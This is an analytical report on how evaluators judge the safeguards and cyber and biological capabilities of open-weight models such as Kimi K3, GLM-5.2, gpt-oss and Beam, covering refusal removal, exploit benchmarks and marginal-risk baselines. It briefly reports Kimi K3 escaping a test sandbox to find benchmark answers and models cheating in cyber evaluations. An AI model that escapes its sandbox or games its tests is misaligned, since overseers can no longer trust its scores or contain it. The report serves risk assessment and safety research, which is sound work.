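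CAISI's score does not establish that Moonshot could train a model to avoid a subject and spent its effort on politics. That is the usual inference, and Clark had drawn the same one about DeepSeek. It is plausible, particularly since TC260's requirements cover political answers in detail, but CAISI measured agreement with talking points, not refusals to answer. A model could pick up those claims from Chinese-language training text without anyone at Moonshot intending it, which would produce the same gap between languages. The published evaluation also has no results on biological refusals, so it cannot show that Moonshot neglected biology in favour of politics.

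DeepSeek wrote its safety questions in Chinese and then translated them, and a company preparing for Chinese rules might train refusals mainly in Chinese. If a model answers 90 of 100 hazardous questions in English, a tester should therefore repeat them in Chinese before concluding that the safeguard is missing.

### What Kimi K3.1 Pro reveals about earlier Kimi models

Moonshot told evaluators what it intended for Kimi K3.1 Pro and gave them an accompanying measurement. The company had noticed that its models' ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as it scaled up post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial general training. According to Maier, Moonshot traced this ability to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

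Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. The removal therefore doubled the share of unsolved tasks, from 9.5% to 19%.

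Whether 81% counts as a failure depends on the specification. If Moonshot had wanted a model that could not write exploits, the removal would have failed. Its stated aim, quoted by AsiaOne, was to avoid releasing open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, which the unfiltered Kimi would have beaten but the released version did not. Moonshot also placed K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. On these figures, the safeguard met Moonshot's stated aim.

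An evaluator can agree to judge a safeguard against its intended aim and still object to that aim. Moonshot's standard is relative to competitors' models, so the hacking ability it permits rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger one. A safeguard can meet a specification that is too lax, and the company needs to know whether the problem is the safeguard or the specification.

The announcement is much less informative about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. K3 also performed well below the strongest models in the institutes' tests, so Moonshot could have applied the same principle in July and decided that K3 was too weak to need any removal. The announcement and the assessment therefore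 do not show that Moonshot overlooked hacking in July and corrected the mistake in October.

K3's score of 33.3% on Moonshot's test does not show whether Moonshot filtered K3's data as well. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer model as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on post-training. Hacking ability rose with that training, so K3 would have scored lower than the newer model with or without a filter.

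Moonshot may also have adopted its policy in response to events after July. In August, as Constantin noted, K3 escaped a test sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online. The week before K3.1 Pro's launch, according to AsiaOne, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware. Although a successor's policy is strong evidence about the successor, it is therefore weak evidence about older models, and hardly any evidence about Kimi K2 Thinking, which was released almost a year earlier.

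### How much silence proves

A developer's silence suggests that a safeguard is missing only if a developer with a safeguard would probably have mentioned it. An evaluator has to estimate and compare how likely silence would be with the safeguard and without it.

Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a biological safeguard. A developer that normally documents its work might not mention a safeguard 10% of the time when it has one and 90% of the time when it has none. Its silence would lower the chance of a safeguard to 10%. A developer that rarely publishes anything might stay silent 80% of the time with a safeguard and 95% of the time without one. Its silence would lower the chance only to about 46%, so the evaluator would learn almost nothing from it.

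The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. If one of them omitted biological safeguards from a new model's card, that would be evidence that the model lacked them. DeepSeek's silence in early 2025 was weaker evidence, because the company later described a working filter that it had not documented when it released R1. Chinese companies may also have reported safeguards to their regulator, which would make public silence more likely even where safeguards exist.

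Just Security's article overlooks this when it contrasts American developers, which test rigorously and publish extensively, with Chinese developers, which "do neither". DeepSeek's supplement is a counterexample on both counts, despite its gaps on biology. Published documents from American companies also have gaps. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini, acknowledged that the full safety mechanisms of closed models remain opaque, which limits direct comparison.

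An omission from a detailed document is more informative than having no document at all. DeepSeek listed 28 test topics, and biological weapons were not among them. Maier's account of the K3.1 Pro launch describes the removal of security data at length but mentions no similar removal of biology data. If Moonshot had also removed hazardous biology data, it would have had every reason to say so in the same announcement, so it probably did not remove any.

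### Whether the view rewards developers for saying nothing

People who judge models purely by behaviour object that this view lets a company escape a bad report by publishing nothing. Defenders of the view reply that evaluators give no credit for unknown intentions. If an undocumented model answers 90 of 100 hazardous questions, the evaluator reports the 90 answers and states that no safeguard is known. Anyone hosting the model should plan as if it had none. The evaluator leaves out only a judgement about whether a safeguard failed or was never there, and getting that judgement wrong would not protect anyone.

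Evaluators can also apply a default specification if the developer has supplied none, provided they publish it. They don't need a foreign specification for a Chinese service, because the Chinese standards committee TC260 named malware and biological and chemical weapons as risks in 2024. A developer that considers the default unfair can publish its own threat model and explain the difference.

This reply only partly answers the objection, because companies that disclose such results still expose themselves to criticism. DeepSeek reported that R1 without its filter gave unsafe responses to 85.9% of jailbreak prompts, and Moonshot reported that its deliberately weakened model still solves 81% of exploit tasks. Critics can quote both figures, but they have nothing comparable for competitors that ran no such test or did not publish the result. McCaslin and colleagues' checklist and the Future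 of Life Institute's index partly correct this imbalance by grading disclosure itself, so companies that disclose nothing lose marks. That will change behaviour only if buyers and regulators take the grades into account.

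## The view that only capability counts once weights can be downloaded

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals, so some evaluators care little about an open-weight model's refusal rate or its developer's intentions. They want to know what the model could do for someone who has removed the refusals.

The argument is that developers keep little control over a model after releasing its weights. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban accounts, improve its filters or withdraw the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that a developer permanently loses these options by publishing the weights, because people can copy the weights and run them in private. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy ideas assume a small number of companies whose services governments can influence.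 In his view, open models as strong as Moonshot's Kimi K3 completely change that.

CAISI gave a similar caution in its assessment of GLM-5.2, calling its safeguard results a "lower bound" because they measured only how easily someone could misuse the model by prompting it. A model that answers dangerous questions when asked plainly is easy to misuse, whatever later tests find. But if it refuses them all, that shows only that someone who relies on prompts would struggle to misuse it. On this view, DeepSeek-V3.1's very low refusal rate on BioTIER is evidence of a problem, but a 95% refusal rate for the same weights would be only weak evidence of safety.

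### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied this reasoning to its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers usually estimated the harm from open-weight releases by counting refusals, which shows only how the model behaves before anyone modifies it. They instead trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and tested those.

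The assumed attacker had expertise in machine learning, good infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

The biology results show how badly refusals can distort a capability score. One test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The version trained for biology scored above the human expert baseline, which OpenAI put at about 20%.

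The trained version still fell short of human specialists at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat the company's closed model o3 once, by a single point, and scored lower on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or hacking, even after the extra training.

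The released model and the worst-case model performed almost the same at hacking. The released gpt-oss never refused a task in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Further training raised its score on professional-level hacking puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues traced most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early, which training on hacking did little to fix.

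OpenAI had also reduced the amount of biology in the model's training data, cutting several datasets roughly in half. OpenAI's o4-mini had not had the same cut, so it served as a comparison. Once both models had stopped refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The cut was a sincere attempt at a model-level safeguard, but it had no measurable effect for an evaluator to credit.

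Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might have underestimated the worst case because their training sets were small and their tools simple. Outside evaluators face a bigger difficulty, since few of them could match the training methods and budget OpenAI used for every model that DeepSeek or Z.ai releases. They mostly test the weights as released and treat the score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

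### ExploitBench and The Last Ones

The most detailed recent capability tests of Chinese open-weight models are about hacking. Most of the figures for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 come from two of these tests.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) collects 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. The model receives the vulnerable code and the patch that later fixed it, so it doesn't have to discover the flaw. It has 300 turns, each consisting of some reasoning and one use of a tool, to develop an attack that exploits the flaw.

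Lee and Brumley objected to earlier tests that counted a crash as a successful attack. They divided the work into 16 milestones in five tiers:

1. Run the faulty code.
2. Trigger the bug, for instance by crashing the program.
3. Gain some control over memory inside V8's protected area.
4. Extend that control beyond the protected area.
5. Take over the program and run code of the attacker's choosing, known as arbitrary code execution.

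Software checks each milestone automatically, so a model gets no credit for merely claiming to have reached it.

Lee and Brumley tested nine models in May 2026, and nearly all of them could run the faulty code for almost every bug. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 of the 41 bugs but never gained control of memory in the standard setup, while Z.ai's GLM 5.1 gained control of memory for three. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, achieved full code execution on 18 bugs. None of the eight public models achieved it in the standard setup.

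CAISI scores ExploitBench by the percentage of available milestones a model reaches, so a score of 32% doesn't mean that a model can exploit a third of the vulnerabilities. If all 16 milestones applied to every bug, a model that only ran the faulty code each time would score 12.5%. A model that also reached every milestone in the second tier would score 31% without having built any part of a usable attack.

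The Last Ones tests whether a model can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model must explore the network, steal credentials and move from machine to machine to take sensitive data from a protected database. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test does not cover breaking in from outside.

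### What Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 could do

UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 achieved full code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

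The order was the same on The Last Ones. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Someone who has the weights can keep trying, though, so a single success may matter more to them than the average. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success.

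Retrying is much safer in a simulation than in a real network. UK AISI and CAISI noted that The Last Ones has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route to the target that its designers built in. Wallace and colleagues had similarly noted, in discussing gpt-oss, that an attacker can make hundreds of attempts in private but may not want to do so on a live system. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. That is a serious ability for a model with public weights, but it is far from being able to break into every company.

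GLM-5.2 has two official scores on ExploitBench. CAISI's own report, completed on 8 July, gives 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points, while the joint assessment two weeks later gives 24%. The difference is large compared with that margin, and neither document explains it.

A change in the test setup is one possible cause. For the earlier figure, CAISI used its own version of ExploitBench, with automatic reminders for the model to keep working. The joint assessment doesn't state whether it used the same settings. Lee and Brumley found that such reminders could change results a great deal. With them, the number of bugs for which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained some control of memory rose from 13 to 22, while the number for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. The safest comparison for K3's 32% is therefore the 24% from the same assessment. K3 scores higher than GLM-5.2 with either figure.

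ExploitBench covers one specialised skill, and GLM-5.2 looked stronger in broader tests. In CAISI's test of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, compared with 48.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 70.5% for GPT-5.5. UK AISI gave it 70 shorter tasks at four levels of difficulty, and it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The answer affects worst-case estimates, because better supporting software might help a model keep to a plan but would not give it a skill it lacks.

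### CAISI's single scale for cyber capability

CAISI combines results from different tests into one capability figure per model. It uses item response theory, a method developed for human exams, in which students' answers determine both how able each student is and how hard each question is. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

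pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The chance rises towards 100% as capability climbs above difficulty and falls towards zero as capability drops below it. On CAISI's charts, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 200 points above it has a 76% chance and a model 400 points above it has a 91% chance.

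The method lets CAISI compare models that have not taken all the same tests and estimate missing results. For example, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro only some of the 285 hacking puzzles and used the method to estimate that the model would have solved 32% of the full set.

Kimi K3's position on this scale is much less certain than the other models' positions. The institutes ran only a few tests on K3 because of how it was hosted, and its overall cyber figure came only from ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The other models' figures came from more tasks across more kinds of hacking.

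A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that tasks are either passed or failed, that their difficulties are known, and that K3 has a 50% chance of passing each. Its 95% interval from 41 tasks would be about ±106 points. Adding the 285 puzzles, if they were equally difficult, would narrow it to about ±38 points. Real intervals would be wider, since tasks that a model almost always solves or fails reveal little about its level.

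Testing models on more browser vulnerabilities would not remove all the uncertainty, because the formula gives each model a single capability figure, as if a model good at one kind of hacking were equally good at the rest. A model that is weak at attacking browsers but strong at cryptography would get too low a figure from ExploitBench alone, and adding similar tasks would make that figure more precise but still too low.

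### How many months open-weight models trail

If refusals offer no lasting protection, a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone once an open-weight model acquires it. UK AISI therefore measures how long that takes by finding the earlier closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between their releases. It regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare with the strongest closed models before attackers can get similar abilities without the safeguards.

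UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind. The gap was shorter on AISI's 70 brief tasks and longer on simulated networks, but AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because they came from fewer tests. Lyptus Research made an estimate based on 291 tasks, which The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lee and Barry (2026) published the newest estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for the research group Epoch AI.

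| Source of the estimate | Open-weight models | Months behind on cyber |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Open models in general | About 5.7 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

These groups agree on a gap of roughly half a year. They used different tasks, so the small differences between their results do not show whether the gap grew between July and October. The gap in general ability seems to be shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at four months in May 2026, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. Moonshot had deliberately reduced that model's hacking ability, so its general ranking is a poor guide to its cyber risk.

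The estimates also cannot show how long the next gap will be. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautioned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. In June 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open-weight progress had already made it pointless to debate who should have access to Mythos. CAISI's figures suggest this was premature, since Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, more than twice the score of GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model for hacking.

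His argument became stronger over the summer. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai used the time for safety tests with selected security partners and then released the weights under a permissive licence. If only capability counts, any refusals Z.ai strengthened in those two weeks mattered little, and the delay helped to the extent that the partners found and fixed flaws in their own software.

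Epoch AI then tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Mozilla, its developer, publishes some security fixes in the source code before users receive them in an update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. This is better evidence of danger than a benchmark percentage, because the software is in everyday use and an ordinary criminal could afford the attacks.

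### When a capability score is too low or too high

People who consider only capability still need to know about refusals, because a refusal can look like a lack of ability, as it did in the gpt-oss biology test. CAISI ran its capability tests without the filters around the closed American models, but it left in place the refusals trained into every model. Its results therefore fall short of the worst case, which is what matters on this view.

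Refusals probably had little effect on the cyber results. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, but UK AISI got past this by repeating the task. Evaluators cannot assume that refusals have as little effect on biology results in general, or on the results of an undocumented model whose refusals nobody has counted.

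A score can also be low because the testers didn't give the model enough time or the right tools. Lyptus Research measured how long a hacking task a model could complete, based on the hours a human would need. For OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, the figure rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers let it process ten million tokens, or fragments of text, instead of two million. GPT-5.5 achieved full code execution on one ExploitBench task only when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own coding tool, which also cut the average cost of an attempt from about $51 to $10.

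Testing models more intensively does not necessarily change how they compare. When UK AISI repeated its shorter tasks with 20 times as many tokens per task, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones. Estimates of how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones may therefore be more reliable than statements about what a model can do. However, UK AISI thought its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to bring out their full ability.

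Further training is harder to allow for. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Z.ai therefore took two months to get from GLM-5.2 to a much better hacking model. OpenAI had found that extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, so the room for improvement evidently varies between models. Few attackers have Z.ai's staff and computers, but a government might, and testing the released weights would not show how much a government could improve the model.

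Some errors raise scores instead. UK AISI reported in July 2026 finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model gets credit for a skill it may not have when it finds the answer by a route the testers did not intend, as Kimi K3 later did when it left its sandbox. Evaluators need to read the records of successful attempts before treating a high score as the minimum a model can do.

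### Safeguards that still protect someone

Some safeguards reduce the capability itself, so a capability test measures their effect directly. For example, Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which counts in the company's favour even if an evaluator ignores refusals. The protection may not last, though, because UK AISI tested this kind of data removal in open-weight protein models and found it effective but not necessarily durable after further training.

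Refusals and filters also protect against misuse by people who never download the weights. Many people use a model through its developer's website, where filters such as DeepSeek's still apply. Running the largest models privately takes powerful hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each the weights alone would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has.

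Most attackers would not need the skill to alter a downloaded model themselves, because one skilled person can publish an altered copy for everyone else. Other companies can also host the model for paying customers, with or without filters. Use is cheap too. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

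How much refusals matter therefore depends on who is likely to cause the harm. Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced groups using AI to expand their operations. Such groups could easily get around refusals, so capability is the right measure for them. OpenAI's threshold for biology concerns novices, who may give up after a refusal or never learn that an altered copy exists. If an open-weight model has strong biology skills, a high refusal rate might deter some novices for a while, and an evaluator who ignored it would slightly overstate the danger.

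## The view that only added risk counts, and the choice of baseline

Some evaluators judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what is already available. A capability score does not measure this, because it describes only what the model can do. If attackers could already download an equally capable model, the new one may give them very little. This approach seems no harder to apply to a model without documentation, because evaluators do not need to know which safeguards the developer intended. However, they must choose a baseline for comparison, and that choice can reverse their conclusion.

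Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, explain why marginal risk is easier to measure than absolute (total) risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody can reliably estimate absolute risk. Evaluators can still compare two models without knowing exactly how dangerous either one is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the idea to a whole attack. The modellers first estimate how each step would go without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert advice. They then make a second estimate that includes a model's help, and the difference between the two is the marginal risk.

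In a hypothetical case, a group trying to make a biological weapon has a 1% chance of success on its own and a 1.5% chance with help from model A. Another company then releases model B, which would help equally well. B adds half a percentage point if the baseline is no AI help, but nothing if the baseline already includes A. Each company could truthfully say that withdrawing only its own model would leave the group's chance at 1.5%, although it would be 1% without either model.

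The size of the starting risk matters too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for hazards that AI makes worse rather than creates, such as cyberattacks, and expressing the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### The case for comparing releases

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue on behalf of open-weight developers that releasing a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain. Withholding it, they argue, would deprive researchers and small companies of a useful model and barely inconvenience an attacker.

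They would therefore match precautions to how a model compares with the strongest closed models. A model that surpasses them would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them would need standard tests and shared safety guidance. One well below them would need only a simplified evaluation and self-governance.

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, developed the framework with Z.ai, whose open-weight models are less capable than the best closed models and might qualify for the lighter treatment. But the framework isn't simply self-serving, because Tse and colleagues also want developers to simulate attackers who retrain the model, and to set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed services.

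Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies marginal risk to the American company's first open-weight model, Beam, which has 501 billion parameters. Reflection AI rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. The company defines a Limited model as one that does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence, or materially expand the threats people face, relative to comparable open-weight models. A very dangerous model could therefore receive the same rating if comparable open-weight models were equally dangerous.

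### What each baseline can answer

Five baselines come up most often in tests of dangerous capabilities, and each answers a different question.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No AI help | How much does the model add to search engines and textbooks? |
| Human experts | Does the model know things that people normally need a specialist for? |
| Best earlier open-weight model | What does the release give someone who already downloads models? |
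| Closed model with filters on | What does the release give someone who otherwise relies on public services? |
| Closed model with filters off | How close is the model to the strongest ability that exists? |

Comparing a model with an expert baseline measures its skill rather than the risk it adds. Few attackers can consult a virologist, so a model that performs worse than one could still help them. A model that outscores virologists on an exam may still be unable to guide a beginner through laboratory work.

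The two closed-model baselines are easy to confuse because they can involve the same model. CAISI used both in its assessment of GLM-5.2. For the capability tests, it ran Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off. For the safeguard tests, it ran the public versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and two earlier Opus models, including any classifiers that detect particular dangerous subjects. It added no filters to GLM-5.2 or the other Chinese models, because someone hosting them privately would have none.

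These baselines lead to different conclusions about GLM-5.2's ability to write exploits. With the filters off, Opus 4.8 was well ahead of GLM-5.2. But an ordinary criminal cannot use that version of Opus, and in SpaceXAI's published CyberGym results, Opus 4.8 refused every task. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI ran to test for refusals. A weaker model that always answers may add a good deal of risk if a closed model's filters work, but it adds much less if criminals can get past them.

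Saying that an open-weight model is "behind the frontier" therefore does not establish that its marginal risk is small. The evaluator also has to say which versions of the frontier models an attacker could use.

### Beam's biology scores

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 questions about practical laboratory work with pathogens that could be used as weapons. Reflection AI gave it to Beam and 12 other open-weight models, and Beam scored highest, with 61%. That result is alarming when compared with human experts, because according to SecureBio, a score of 31% is better than that of the median expert biologist answering questions in their own field.

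It is unremarkable compared with other open-weight models. GLM-5.2 scored 60.7%, and Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max each scored 60%. Chance could easily produce a one-point gap on a test of 100 questions.

Both readings are accurate. Even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%, so the expert reference no longer separates one open-weight model from another. It suggests instead that the whole group has knowledge once largely confined to specialists. Comparing the models shows that Beam added little to that knowledge, but this doesn't establish that the level they have all reached is safe.

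Beam's rank also depended on the test and the scoring. It tied for third in virology and came eighth in two tests of more general biology. On a task about getting DNA orders past suppliers' safety checks, its average score of 27.9% put it eleventh. When Reflection AI counted the best of three attempts, Beam scored 51.6% and rose to fifth. An attacker can usually try more than once, so the best-of-three score may be more relevant.

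Refusals can distort these comparisons. Reflection AI marked an answer wrong unless it exactly matched the correct one, and it did not count refusals separately on the pathogen test. If Beam refused some questions, its 61% score understates its knowledge. Thinking Machines used a better check, described in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It trained its Inkling models to stop refusing and tested those versions, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

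How good Beam's safeguards look also depends on the baseline. Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts, so it answered about a third of the questions that an ordinary member of the public should not get answers to. That result is poor by the standard that it should refuse them all, but good compared with other open-weight models. Only Muse Glimmer refused more, at 77.1%, while gpt-oss 120B refused 61.3% and the other ten refused 35.9% or less.

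Beam's result looks middling beside SecureBio's figures for closed models, such as 73.4% for GPT-5, but Reflection AI used different graders and fewer runs. SecureBio's figure for gpt-oss 120B was about 14 points lower than Reflection AI's. That is more than the gap between Beam and GPT-5, so these numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the two.

If we count only added risk, Beam's refusals achieve little, because someone it refuses can try one of the ten more permissive models. By the same logic, Beam would have added little risk even if it had refused nothing. A developer that accepts this reasoning has almost no reason to train refusals, except to stop novices who don't look for another model.

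### The uplift trial

Reflection AI ran a small uplift trial, which measures how well people perform a task with a model's help, because exam questions cannot measure this. The analysis covered 20 participants with non-scientific backgrounds and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3 at its maximum reasoning setting. The company concealed which model each person used.

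The participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus, relying only on their assigned model. Nobody did any laboratory work. A specialist marked each plan against 14 weighted pass-or-fail items, which made up 80% of the final score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan progressed through the necessary stages. The designers left several important items out of the marking scheme so that the scheme would not be hazardous.

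| Result | Kimi K3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 6.6 | 0.4 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored zero | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

One Kimi participant scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the group's mean would have been about 1.1.

The trial suits the question Reflection AI wanted to answer, which was whether Beam helps novices more than a model they can already download. Only one of Beam's ten users scored above zero, which is some evidence that Beam is not dramatically more helpful. Two people in the comparison group scored above zero, but a difference of one person could easily happen by chance, so the trial is not good evidence that Beam is safer. Reflection AI acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant, but still describes a "slight observed relative safety advantage" for Beam.

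The company also concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot establish this, because it had no group working without AI and so did not measure how much either model helps beyond a search engine. If unaided novices would all have scored zero, Kimi K3 may have helped one person in ten a great deal.

Ten people are also too few to rule out occasional successes. If a quarter of novices could write a good plan with Beam, about 6% of ten-person groups would still include no one who could. A real attacker would have far more than five hours and could remove Beam's refusals, which may have lowered its scores. But even the score of 56 does not mean that the plan would work, because the marking scheme was incomplete and nobody tested the plan.

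### How the baseline can rise

The main objection to counting only marginal risk is that a model can pass by being no worse than its baseline, even if nobody has established that the baseline's own risk is acceptable. Reflection AI's choice of Kimi K3 as the baseline for Beam's biological risk illustrates this problem. Evaluators know little about the safeguards Moonshot intended for K3. If Beam passes, the next developer can then use Beam as its baseline.

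A chain of this kind already exists. In July 2026, Thinking Machines defended the release of Inkling partly by reporting that outside testers had found no capabilities that would meaningfully raise risk beyond existing open-weight models. By November, Reflection AI had compared Beam with 12 models, including an Inkling model and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Future of Life Institute had found no dangerous-capability results from DeepSeek for V4.

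If each release were allowed 5% more risk than the last, the risk would double after 15 releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make total risk grow exponentially. It rejects justifying each open-weight release by comparison with the developer's previous one.

A fixed baseline would show the growth in combined risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, every release can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Developers often don't make clear which baseline they use, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also describes their baselines as inconsistent.

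Comparisons with competitors would have been reassuring in 2025 as well. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of hands-on biology knowledge in August 2025. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models were then within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. On the pathogen test in 2026, the leading models scored nearly double the expert reference. The tests differ, so the figures do not measure progress, but in both years a new model could look ordinary compared with its competitors.

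The baseline can also deteriorate quickly. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to risk relative to competitors. If one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, several others could cite it as a reason to weaken theirs. OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent this by requiring the company to rigorously confirm the other model's capability, announce any change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

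A competitor's actions are hardest to confirm when it publishes nothing. A company that judged DeepSeek by R1's weights alone would have missed the filter that DeepSeek later described, and might have relaxed its own safeguards to match a service that was better protected than it appeared. Outsiders would also struggle to check the company's decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms that others could verify.

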